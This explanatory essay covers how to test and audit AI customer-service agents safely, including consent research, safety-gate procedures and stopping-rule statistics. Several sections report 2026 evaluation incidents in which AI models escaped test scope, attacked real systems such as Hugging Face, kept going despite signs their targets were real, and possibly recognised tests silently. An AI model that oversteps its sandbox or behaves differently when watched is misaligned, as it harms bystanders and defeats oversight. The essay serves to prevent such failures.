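| How often will a new version make false promises? | Replay, one reply at a time, with identifying details removed | Rare failures and mistakes that build up over several replies |
| Can the new version handle this week's requests without errors or delays? | Shadow mode | How customers would respond to its answers |
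| Would offering vouchers more often satisfy more customers? | Off-policy evaluation, if the old agent chose at random with known odds | The effect of anything the old agent never did |
| Would the agent misuse access in a tempting situation? | A simulated audit in a sealed copy, continued from a recorded conversation if an invented one is too easy to recognise | Whether the agent recognised the test without saying so |
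| Do worried customers give up on the chat? | Recruited people first, then a small live test if their behaviour can't settle the question | How long any effect lasts |

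## When is a live test justified despite the risk?

Once a new agent is released, customers will meet it whether or not it was tested on them first. Suppose the new version of a retailer's agent has passed every check with test accounts and replay. The retailer can try it in 300 conversations, count the mistakes and withdraw it if there are too many. Or it can switch all 50,000 monthly conversations to the new version and wait for complaints. The faults are the same either way, but the full release exposes many more customers to them. It also has no stopping rule, a condition set in advance for ending a test. And because no customers remain on the old version for comparison, if complaints rise by a tenth in December, the retailer can't tell whether the agent or the Christmas rush caused the increase.

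### Releasing an untested agent

Decision-makers often find it easier to release something untested than to test it first. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it simpler to roll out programmes on a large scale, despite their uncertain effects, than to introduce them gradually so that researchers could study them. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) showed policymakers evidence that a widely used programme didn't work, and the policymakers then wanted fewer experiments.

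By this argument, a total ban on live tests is unjustified. Under such a ban, the retailer could keep its old agent forever or replace it for everyone at once, as long as it didn't measure the results. Keeping the old agent can also harm customers. If it wrongly refuses 200 refunds a month that the new version would grant, every month of delay costs 200 customers money. In finance, some regulators require tests on live systems.

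Companies can easily misuse the argument that a live test adds no risk because they would have released the agent anyway. Only a company that is prepared to withdraw the agent can use this argument, and it must still show that another week with test accounts wouldn't be enough.

### Results that exist only in real use

Only the customer knows whether her problem is solved, even if a program can check that a refund reached the right account. Fin first replays past conversations, then tries each change to its customer-service agent on part of its live traffic to see how people react. Its main measure is the resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the customer confirms that the agent helped or needs no human afterwards. The rate rose from about 30% in early 2023 to 76%. Fin credits many small improvements, all of which it confirmed in live tests. This is a vendor's account of its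 own product, but it is hard to see how the company could have measured the resolution rate with invented customers.

A live test can still mislead if it counts every complaint that needs no human afterwards as resolved, because that includes shoppers who gave up in disgust. Fin acknowledges that a company can raise its resolution rate by making staff harder to reach, which lowers customer satisfaction. It has held back changes that clearly improved the rate because they made handovers to staff worse. The retailer should therefore define a resolved complaint before the test, for example as one where the money arrived and the customer didn't complain again within two weeks.

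Some effects appear too slowly for a short test to find. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people change their behaviour in response to a deployed system. If word spreads that the retailer's agent never asks for a photo of a damaged parcel, more customers may claim damage. A week-long test of 300 conversations would probably end before that happened. Such effects are therefore a reason to monitor the agent after release, not to run the test.

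Realism also matters when the auditor is looking for hidden flaws, because an artificial test may miss them. Suppose one new version in five has a serious flaw. If a version passes a test that catches nine in ten such flaws, the chance that it has one falls from 20% to about 2%. If an artificial test catches only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%, and customers will probably find any flaw it missed.

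This argument justifies real conditions only where they affect the answer. AISI's agents had internet access so they could download tools, which didn't require the ability to message a real programmer. Similarly, a retailer studying how worried customers react needs real customers, but it can still have staff approve each refund. An auditor who asks for realism should have to say which part of the test must be real.

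### Do people object to experiments as such?

It seems odd to object to a test but not to a release that exposes customers to the same agent. Many people make this kind of objection, according to *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019). Across 16 studies, 5,873 people in the United States each read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on every doctor's badge scored 3.93 on average, and hanging it in every treatment room scored 4.35. An experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other scored 2.74.

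In other areas, such as genetic testing and the design of self-driving cars, people also objected more to an experiment than to the policies it compared. For retirement plans, 37% objected to the experiment, while 19% objected to each of the policies in it. However, people objected no more to an experiment on basic income than to the policies it compared. Healthcare workers reacted much as other people did.

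Meyer and colleagues also read participants' explanations in four of the experiments. Among people who read about an experiment comparing two policies, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told those affected. Fewer than 1% of people who read about one of those policies being imposed on everyone made that complaint. None of the descriptions mentioned consent. Meyer and colleagues conclude that if neither policy is objectionable or clearly better, comparing them is morally no worse than imposing one untested.

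Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute that people dislike experiments as such. They imagine a trial that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the trial, even though only 30% object to each dessert. A fair comparison would compare each person's view of the experiment with their view of the option they like least. Because Meyer's participants had each rated only one decision, Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this comparison for seven of the nine scenarios. The experiments scored 3.48 and the less popular options 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the other two scenarios, both medical, were flawed. For instance, the director in the checklist experiment seemed to withhold a cheap, life-saving measure for no reason.

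In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below their least favourite policy. Across all five, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst choice, 37% ranked it as the best.

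Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) describes seven replications with 5,200 people. The one that copied an original study exactly found the same aversion. The six that changed the wording, countries or recruitment did not, according to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. But Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) object in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the replications changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered. They also say that some measures in those six studies did show aversion.

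People's objections to an experiment seem to depend a good deal on its subject. For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated a trial below their least favourite of the options being tested, but average aversion to trials of new COVID drugs and vaccines was close to zero. For *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 2,114 Dutch people and found majority support for experiments on five of six public policies. About a third of respondents worried about the lack of consent, a third didn't, and the rest were neutral.

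None of these studies covered customers' views of a faulty refund agent. At most, they show that some people judge an experiment more harshly than the policies it tests. That is a poor reason to ban all live tests, but it doesn't show that such tests are acceptable. People who accept an untested release but want consent for a test could resolve the inconsistency by demanding consent for both, which Meyer and colleagues agree is often reasonable.

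Their conclusion also depends on both options already being acceptable. A retailer can't assume that about an agent it has never tested, since the new version might send one shopper's address to another. The retailer has to use test accounts and replay to make serious faults unlikely before a live test is comparable to choosing between a badge and a poster.

### The Facebook study and consent

In 2014, Facebook users learned that the company had altered about 700,000 users' feeds for a week to study their emotions, as Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* recounts. Facebook showed some randomly chosen users more of their friends' sad posts and others more of the happy ones. People who saw sadder posts then wrote slightly more negative posts, and happier posts had the opposite effect. According to Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, commentators accused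 the company of using customers as guinea pigs, and several other companies stopped working with academics on experiments.

Defenders of live testing can point out that Facebook chooses which posts people see every day without asking them. Dietvorst and colleagues think Facebook's study caused anger because it included showing people sadder posts, which they would have disliked even if Facebook had done it to everybody. In Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn's *Critical condition*, participants accepted company experiments, even deceptive ones, when they accepted every policy being tested. On this view, a company should look hardest at the worst treatment any customer could receive.

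That doesn't answer the complaint about consent, because even a harmless treatment can involve using people for a purpose they never agreed to. Facebook could probably have learned much the same by recruiting volunteers, telling them that their feeds might change for a week, and withholding the details until the end. Volunteers may differ from other users, and knowing about the study might affect their mood, so the answer would have been less precise. Facebook would have needed to explain why the extra precision justified not asking. Under the necessity rule, curiosity about emotions in general is a weaker reason than the need to find a fault that is about to cost customers money.

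*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests telling people afterwards if telling them in advance would spoil the result. The DETOUR Act, a proposed US law, would have gone further by requiring online services to give notice and obtain consent for behavioural experiments on their users, including comparisons of two versions of a page (*The Patterns of Digital Deception*, 2024).

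### Audits the operator has not agreed to

Some audits need to be secret because the organisation would behave better if it knew it was being tested. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars polluted less in official tests than on the road. They also note that AI companies are sharing less about their systems, which makes outside tests more valuable.

Investigators of housing discrimination have long used paired testing. Two people with similar incomes and requirements, one black and one white, separately ask an estate agent about the same flat. The investigator compares what the agent tells and shows each person. An agent who knew about the test could treat both well until it was over. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has funded national studies like this since the 1970s.

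Economists do something similar with invented job applications. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés to answer more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans received about 50% more calls than equally strong résumés with names common among black Americans.

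These tests take time from people who never agreed to help. If recruiters spent two minutes on each of the 5,000 résumés, they would lose about 167 hours in total, but only about eight minutes per advertiser. An estate agent could lose an afternoon and the chance of a commission. A real applicant might lose an interview to a fictitious one. Researchers therefore usually send each employer only a few applications and turn down interviews promptly. Housing testers ask questions and view flats but don't sign leases.

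Discrimination tests are probably necessary. Applicants in an employer's records differ in many ways besides race, so the effect of race is hard to isolate, and the employer controls who can see the records. Recruiters are unlikely to answer honestly if asked whether they discriminate. Test results can also help people who have no other way to prove why they were rejected.

An operator's expected refusal isn't enough to justify a secret test. Secrecy must also be needed to get an accurate result. The Minnesota researchers who sent flawed patches to Linux could have asked its senior maintainers for permission without warning the reviewers. But asking a landlord suspected of discrimination for permission would warn the person being tested.

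An outside audit may not need a live test. The news organisation ProPublica analysed public records to examine COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. This method put no defendants at risk. ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against black defendants, but the developer disagreed, using a different definition of fairness.

Testing a public chatbot can also do very little harm. In 2024, reporters at The Markup, a US news site, tested New York City's chatbot for businesses with questions an owner might ask. It wrongly replied that employers could take a share of workers' tips. No official had to answer the questions, and the reporters could warn readers before someone followed the advice.

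A journalist or consumer group testing the retailer's agent has to be more careful, because the agent can act. It could pay out real money over an invented complaint or pass the complaint to a member of staff. But two volunteers could each place a genuine order, then ask the agent for the other's address. If it revealed the address, the only person exposed would be someone who had agreed to the risk. They could also report the same late parcel in different dialects, as a paired test of how fairly the agent treats customers. If the retailer knew which accounts they were using, it could send them to its best staff.

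### What a deceived employee is owed

People disagree about whether an estate agent, recruiter or shop assistant deserves the same protection as a customer. One side says dealing with strangers is part of the job and the employer pays for the time. Unlike a shopper with a late parcel, recruiters and estate agents also have power over other people's lives, so the public has an interest in how they use it.

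The other side says that an employee is a person with something to lose, not just a representative of an organisation, and that she didn't agree to be deceived. If she works on commission, a false enquiry costs her money. She might also lose her job over one bad conversation that an auditor arranged, even if her employer's instructions were at fault. The Menlo Report calls for respect for people who aren't the target of research, which would often include her.

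There is a reasonable case for giving employees the same protection against loss as customers, but a weaker right to advance notice when warning them would ruin the test. An auditor could compensate employees for lost commission and leave their names out of the report. These measures wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks deception is wrong in itself, and surveys of public opinion can't settle whether it is.

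An auditor who sends an invented complaint to a retailer's AI agent, rather than to a human employee, may not be deceiving anyone. But if the agent passes the complaint to an employee, the auditor is deceiving that person. An auditor who wants to avoid this should end the conversation before the handover.

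## How does a safety gate decide whether a test may run?

The reviewer at a safety gate approves a test, sends it back to its designers for redesign, or refuses it. A test needs redesigning if its question is worthwhile but its method is needlessly harmful. The reviewer should refuse a test if its result would not change any decision, or if the likely harm outweighs the value even in the safest version.

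The procedure below combines the necessity rule from research ethics with practices from security testing.

1. List every real person, account, record and system that the test could touch, including by mistake.
2. Rate each possible harm by how severe it is, whether anyone can undo it and how many people it could affect.
3. Ask whether the result would change a decision, whether a less harmful method could answer the question well enough, and whether the test could involve fewer people.
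4. If a safer method exists, redesign the test around it and start again.
5. Limit what the agent can reach, spend and send.
6. Get approval from someone who doesn't need the test to go ahead.
7. Record the decision and the reasons for it.
8. Before each run, check that everything the approver relied on is still true.

Even a test that seems fully simulated needs the first step. Irregular and Anthropic both thought their evaluations couldn't reach anyone real, so they would probably have skipped a review reserved for live tests.

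### Listing who and what the test could touch

The easiest way to make the list is to go through the agent's tools one at a time. The retailer's order tool reads customers' names, addresses and purchases. Its refund tool spends the company's money and affects the fraud model. Its email tool can reach anyone with an email address. Every handover takes up an employee's time. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends a similar exercise called threat modelling, or working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The guidance was written for cyber tests, but the method also works for agents that already serve customers.

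The reviewer should also consider the tools in combination. Raftari warns that controls can each look acceptable when checked separately, while the agent's combined abilities still let it cause harm. For example, the retailer's order and email tools are more dangerous together than apart.

The reviewer should then ask what would happen if anything the designers call fictional were real. If an invented customer's email address belonged to a real person, what would that person receive? If the dummy payment system were still connected to the bank, how much could the agent spend before anyone noticed? Irregular gave its models the internal addresses of the simulated company they were supposed to attack, but a few still targeted the real website with the same name.

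### Rating each harm

Suppose the retailer's auditors want to send 500 invented complaints to the live agent to see whether it pays out too much. They might rate the possible harms like this:

| Possible harm | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Who could it affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays invented claims | Up to $100,000 in total | Yes, if the auditor owns the accounts that receive the money | The retailer |
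| Staff handle invented complaints | About six minutes for each complaint | No | Staff, and customers waiting in the queue |
| The fraud model starts refusing honest claims | The price of a refund | Partly, if the customer complains and staff spot the mistake | An unknown number of later customers |
| The agent emails a customer's details to a stranger | Anything from a nuisance to a threat to her safety | No | Probably one customer |

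Combining these ratings into one score would be misleading. The retailer could recover the $100,000, which looks like the worst item, but nobody can recover a leaked address. It makes more sense to redesign the test to rule out harms that are both severe and irreversible, and to tolerate small ones the retailer can fix.

The ratings should cover the whole test, not a single run. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model is released. At one incident in 10,000 runs, the upper limit of Irregular's estimate, a test with 5,000 independent runs would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident.

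### Who approves the test, and what they record

The retailer's head of complaints might be a good choice to approve the test, because her team would deal with the consequences. She would need technical help to question the designers, and the authority to say no. The manager who has promised to release the new version on Monday shouldn't approve the test, and neither should an auditor whose fee depends on finishing it. A small company may have to ask someone outside.

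An approver's decision means little if a more senior manager can quietly overrule it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) discusses a related problem for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. It recommends making a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the evaluators' findings, and taking serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The retailer could likewise require anyone who overrules a refusal to explain the decision to its board.

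The record should let somebody reconstruct the test months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the 2026 incidents, asks whether an evaluator that discovers a setup error three months after a test could tell a client if the error affected that client's runs. The commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a receipt, like the records software teams keep of which version ran, with what settings, who approved it and what changed.

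Incomplete records have already hampered investigations. Anthropic found its fourth incident only after examining sessions that its first review had left out, according to Raftari. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, Charnock and colleagues report. The retailer should record refusals and redesigns as well as approvals, so that a team can't take a rejected plan to a different manager without anyone noticing.

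### Conditions for approval

The approver should list in writing the accounts, records and systems that the agent may touch, and rule out everything else. A list of forbidden systems is weaker because it covers only the dangers somebody thought of.

The retailer then has to enforce the scope through the agent's permissions because, as Raftari points out, a written scope doesn't constrain an agent by itself. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A prompt can also be wrong, as in one of OpenAI's evaluations at Irregular, where SC Media reports that the model had internet access even though its instructions said it didn't.

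The auditor should own every account the test uses, so that a wrong refund or a leaked address affects the auditor, not a customer. A test of how real customers react can't meet this condition, so its other limits have to be tighter. The agent should have only the tools the audit question requires. Any login details it needs should expire quickly and be easy to revoke, as the Australian guidance recommends.

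Spending needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment. The retailer's agent can refund up to $200 at a time, but that limit doesn't stop it from granting 500 refunds. The payment system should enforce the cap, because an agent may misread or ignore a limit in its instructions.

Somebody also has to watch the test while it runs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that detecting problems only after an incident won't be enough. People can't do all the watching themselves. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the July attack, or three or four a minute for several days. Software therefore has to check each action, block any outside the scope, and alert a person who decides whether to end the test.

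That person should be named in advance, be on duty throughout the run and be allowed to stop it without asking anyone. Raftari recounts that OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, but nobody stopped the evaluation. Staff later removed the affected system, then resumed cyber evaluations before they had worked out how the warning signs fitted together. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July. The retailer should also try its stop button before the test and check that it cancels pending refunds as well as ending the chats.

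Raftari argues that an agent given an impossible task should be able to report that it is stuck, ask for help or stop, because the longer it searches for a solution, the more likely it is to test its boundaries. If an invented complaint has no solution within the refund policy, the auditor should count "I can't resolve this" as a correct answer.

Finally, the approver needs to see a plan for telling and compensating anyone the test harms. If the agent underpays a refund, the retailer can make up the difference the same day. If it leaks a customer's address, somebody should contact her immediately, since she may need to protect herself. The plan should name who will contact the people harmed and who will pay, and include a way to reach bystanders who aren't in the retailer's customer records.

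Rehearsing the plan can reveal unexpected obstacles. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes how safety filters on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's investigators from analysing material from the attack because the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers.

### Three tests of the retailer's agent

In the first proposal, an auditor wants to know whether the agent will disclose another customer's order. She plans to pick a real customer from the records, claim to be that customer's husband and ask where the parcel is going. If the agent fails the test, the auditor learns a real woman's address, and the reviewer cannot undo that. The result matters because the retailer would delay the release if the agent leaked an address, but the auditor can find out with two test accounts. One places an order for an invented customer, and the other tries to get the details.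 The reviewer decides that the auditor should redesign the test this way and run it in a copy of the shop.

A copy of the service may not reveal a mistake in the permissions on real records. If that doubt is serious enough to affect the release, the auditor can repeat the test on the live service, using two accounts of her own with a genuine order on each. The reviewer should then ask what happens if the agent looks up the wrong person. An auditor who tests under the name Anna Smith might receive the address of a real customer with that name. She should choose a name that no customer has, check again on the morning of the test, and block the agent from sending emails or handing the chat to staff.

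The second proposal is the plan to send 500 invented complaints to the live agent. The designers argue that the retailer could get all the money back because it would go to the auditor's own accounts. That deals with the first harm in the table but none of the others. The test doesn't need real money, since the auditors only want to know how much the agent decides to pay. They can run the agent in a copy of the shop with a dummy payment system, so the decision is again to redesign the test.

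Before each run, someone should request a $1 refund and confirm that no money has left the bank. The retailer could also set a $50 cap on any real payment account the copy might reach by mistake. If the dummy system failed, the retailer would then lose at most $50 instead of $100,000. The copy also needs its own fraud model and no connection to the staff's queue.

In the third proposal, the retailer wants to know whether a new version of the agent resolves real complaints better than the old one. The product team suggests giving it to a tenth of customers for a month, or about 5,000 conversations. The new version has already passed its checks with test accounts, replay and recruited people. None of those methods can show whether a customer with her own money at stake will feel the agent has solved her problem, so a live test may be necessary.

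The reviewer sends the plan back because it doesn't show that the test needs 5,000 conversations, and the team returns with a plan for 300. The new plan tells customers that the agent is new and lets them choose the old one. Staff approve each refund before the agent pays it, and on the same day they correct any refusal that breaks the policy. The new version can't send emails, and a named supervisor can immediately switch everyone back to the old one. The test can now run if the team has already decided which results would stop the release.

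The reviewer should refuse the third proposal if the managers admit that they will release the new version regardless of the test results. The reviewer should also ask why the release doesn't have to pass a review too.

### Rules of engagement and the changes after 2026

Penetration testing has long had an equivalent of the gate's written conditions, called rules of engagement. A client pays security specialists to attack its systems, and the two sides agree on the rules first. According to SC Media, these normally cover the targets, the systems that are off limits, the login details the testers may use, the conditions for stopping, and what happens to the evidence afterwards. The testers must also notify the client if they come across data from live systems.

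These rules assume that both sides know where the test environment ends, but in the 2026 incidents at Irregular they didn't. A correct list of targets was little help when one of the names on it also belonged to a real company. Siddik therefore recommends listing the agent's tools, login details and routes to the network, then testing those routes before the run. He also wants evaluators to preserve logs and to decide beforehand who can pause a test, deal with problems and notify the people affected.

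Rules of engagement also rely partly on the tester's judgement. A human tester who opens a file full of customers' names can stop and phone the client. An agent may have no way to contact anyone, and some of the models in Anthropic's incidents continued after seeing signs that their targets were real.

Irregular has since said it needs to recheck its scenarios, including the invented names, before each run. It plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers to prevent misunderstandings. It is also setting up an internal team to challenge its beliefs about containment. This team is close to an independent reviewer, but it works for the company that sells the tests.

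Anthropic's changes cover more of the procedure. According to Raftari, the company introduced software that blocks suspicious tool calls as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It also described stronger isolation for high-risk tests, validation before each engagement, explicit statements of scope, and checks that the task has a solution. These measures address weaknesses that its own incidents exposed, but they deal mainly with containing a test, and a retailer also has to decide whether to run the test at all.

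AISI comes closer to deciding whether a test may run by requiring testers to justify internet access. It already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber tests. It now says containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test the boundaries.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute has tightened internet controls, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs evaluations. AISI made these changes with support from the NCSC and resumed most of its evaluations the week of publication. It describes the work as a first phase.

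Requiring teams to justify access helps only if someone examines their reasons. AISI's agents had internet access so they could download tools, but a reviewer could have asked for those tools to be provided inside the test environment instead. Similarly, if a team says its agent needs email because customers expect a confirmation, the retailer's reviewer should ask that the agent be able to send only a fixed confirmation, and only to the address on the account.

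### Where a gate can fail

The most serious weakness of a safety gate is that a reviewer can't assess a harm that nobody has listed. Irregular checked its invented company's name, and AISI considered the risk of internet access. Each step resembles part of a gate, yet both organizations reached the wrong answer. A more formal procedure might have done the same.

Strict limits help because they don't depend on predicting what will go wrong. If the retailer's agent can email only addresses that the auditor owns, it can't bother a stranger, even if nobody listed that stranger. Having someone who wasn't involved in the design check the list also helps. A complaints handler may know that customers often share an email address with a relative, which the engineers may not have considered.

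A gate can also become a formality when there isn't enough time. Irregular says it usually has to complete an evaluation in about 48 to 72 hours. A full-day review would take a third to a half of that time. Under that pressure, a tired approver may copy last week's answers, especially if last week's test went well.

Approving a standard test environment once and then reviewing only the changes can save time. The checks before each run can then be mostly automatic, such as confirming that the dummy payment system is in place and that nobody has registered an invented name. But a standing approval can go out of date, as AISI's judgement about internet access did as the models became more capable. The retailer's approval should therefore expire after a few months, and sooner if the company changes the model, gives the agent a new tool or has an incident. An approver who has seen dozens of plans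 without sending one back should probably check whether she is reading them carefully enough.

A gate may also block tests that would have done more good than harm. People will blame an approver if a test she allowed hurts someone, but are unlikely to blame her for a flaw that a refused test would have found. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and an offline test may miss what they could do. AISI kept its highest-risk cyber evaluations on hold for about two months and may have missed something important in that time.

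The retailer's managers might avoid the gate by calling a test a release. If a test of 300 conversations requires a form, an approver and a supervisor on duty, while a release to all 50,000 requires only a manager's signature, the manager has a reason to skip the test. The approver should therefore write down what will happen if she refuses, and a release that could harm customers should face at least as much scrutiny as a test. Most routine tests with invented customers should get through the gate in minutes.

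There is no known controlled evidence that safety gates reduce harm. Raftari proposes many of the same elements, including a written scope that software can enforce, validation before each run, automatic stopping and new approval after an incident, but he presents their benefits as hypotheses for other researchers to test. The case for a gate rests on the incidents, in which certain checks were missing or inadequate, and on the reasonable assumption that better checks would have helped.

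A few months without an incident wouldn't show that the gate works, because incidents were already rare. Even if runs are independent, an evaluator would need about 30,000 in a row without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Researchers could get an answer sooner by planting known hazards in test plans, such as an invented email address that turns out to belong to a real person. They could then give the plans to two groups of reviewers, only one of which follows the gate's steps, and compare how many hazards each group finds and how many safe tests it blocks. The study could use invented plans and volunteer reviewers, so no customers would be at risk.

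## How can a necessary live test expose as few people as possible?

For a live test to reveal that an agent harms customers, the agent must harm one or be stopped just before it does. A better chance of finding a flaw therefore usually means accepting harm to more customers. Stopping the test early, checking often and having staff approve the agent's decisions can all reduce the number harmed.

### How many people a test harms

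Suppose the agent harms each customer with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one harm is therefore

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the average number of people harmed is

E(harmed) = np

In the gift-card example, with p = 1% and n = 300, the formulas give a 95% chance of finding the flaw and three customers harmed on average.

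The retailer needs to see only one of those three harms. If it stops the test at the first, it harms at most one customer, and the average number harmed equals the chance of detection, about 0.95. The test lasts [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p conversations on average, or about 95. Stopping at the first harm spares about two customers on average and doesn't change the chance of finding the flaw.

A stopping rule works only if somebody notices the harm quickly. Suppose the new version handles 17 conversations a day, or 1% of the retailer's traffic. If staff take a day to notice a wrong refund, another 17 customers will have used the agent by then, and the average number harmed rises to 1.1. If nobody notices until the customer complains two weeks later, the average rises to 2.8, almost as many as with no stopping rule. Running all 300 conversations in one morning would be just as bad, because the test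 would be over before anyone had read the first mistake.

Some harms go unnoticed. If staff recognise only half of the wrong refunds, a test that runs to the end still harms three customers on average, but the chance of finding the flaw falls from 95% to 78%.

### Why rare, severe harms need another method

A test that harms nobody doesn't prove that the agent is safe. To find the highest rate of harm that could plausibly produce n clean conversations, an auditor can set the chance of that result to 5%:

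(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If none of n people came to harm, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. They worried that surgeons would assume a technique was safe because no patient had yet suffered a complication.

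After 300 clean conversations, the retailer can be confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At 50,000 conversations a month, that could still mean up to 500 harmed customers a month. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean conversations, which would take nearly five years at 17 a day. Giving the new version to everyone would shorten this to 18 days, but the retailer would then be releasing it before the test was finished.

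A live test harms about as many people when the harm is rare as when it is common. For a 95% chance of seeing the harm, the number of customers tested multiplied by each customer's chance of harm (np) must be about 3, so the test harms about three people if it runs to the end and about one if it stops at the first harm. That may be acceptable for a $40 loss that the retailer can pay back, but not for a leaked address. Rare, severe harms are therefore poor subjects for live tests, and the retailer should use test accounts to look for leaks instead.

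The rule of three also assumes that conversations are independent and that conditions stay the same. If a flaw appears only when a courier goes on strike, 30,000 conversations in an ordinary month may not reveal it.

### Why checking the results early can mislead

The retailer also wants to know whether the new version resolves more complaints than the old one. Analysts usually answer this with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally good. By convention, they treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of a real difference.

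The 5% risk of a false alarm applies only if the analyst checks the results once, at a time she chose in advance. Each extra check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If 20 checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Repeated checks share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, show that someone who keeps checking indefinitely and stops at the first p-value below 5% is certain to find a difference eventually, even if none exists. Even with 10,000 observations, repeated checking can more than double the rate of false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports that checking ordinary p-values after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, severely inflated the false alarm rate in simulated surveys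 with no real effect.

A lucky first week could lead the retailer to release a new version early, even though it is no better than the old one, or is worse. The retailer can prevent this by fixing the number of conversations in advance and judging success only at the end. Fin does this for its customer-service agent, and runs its tests in whole weeks because Monday's customers differ from Saturday's. But waiting until the end to look for harm would leave customers exposed to a faulty agent for the whole test.

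Sequential testing lets an analyst check the results as often as she likes while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen level. In the method Johari and colleagues recommend, she calculates how many times more likely the results would be under a range of possible differences than under no difference. If the two versions being compared are equally good, this ratio averages 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every conversation and stop if the ratio reaches 20.

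The disadvantage is that the results are less precise at any given moment. Suppose the retailer wants to estimate the share of customers who wait longer than any given time. With 300 observations, the formulas in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points if the analyst looks once and about 16 if she watches continuously.

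Lindon and colleagues at Netflix tried sequential tests on two faulty updates to the company's apps. The tests took about 65 seconds to flag an update that made videos slower to start, and about 11 seconds to flag one that stopped some videos from playing. Netflix's previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes. A retailer with 17 test conversations a day collects data much more slowly than Netflix, so it would need days or weeks to detect a problem this way.

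### Limits on harm and the measure of success

A new version can resolve more complaints and also make more serious mistakes. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify tests for improvement and harm separately. For a success measure, the company looks for evidence of improvement. For a guardrail, a measure that mustn't get much worse, it looks for evidence that any decline is smaller than a set margin. It also checks both kinds of measure for deterioration and checks that the experiment itself ran properly.

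A guardrail is stricter than looking for signs of harm, because a small test can easily miss them. Suppose the old version gets 2% of refunds wrong, and the new one gets 6 out of 300 wrong, which is also 2%. The new version's true error rate could still be nearly 4%, so the retailer can't rule out a one-point increase.

An average can also hide large losses for a few customers. Lindon and colleagues point out that two versions of an app can have the same average delay while one makes a few users wait much longer. Similarly, two refund agents could underpay customers by the same average amount, but one might underpay a few people by hundreds of dollars. The retailer should limit large individual losses as well as the average loss.

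The stopping rule for harm can be a simple count. Suppose the retailer is willing to accept one wrong refund in 200 conversations and decides to stop the test at the fifth wrong refund. If the true rate is one in 200, a test of 300 conversations has only about a 2% chance of stopping early. If the true rate is 3%, the chance is about 95%, and the test lasts about 165 conversations on average. Staff can check the count after every conversation without increasing the risk of a false alarm, because a count that reaches five at any point would still be at least five at the end. The retailer should stop the test at the first leaked address.

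### Starting with a small share of customers

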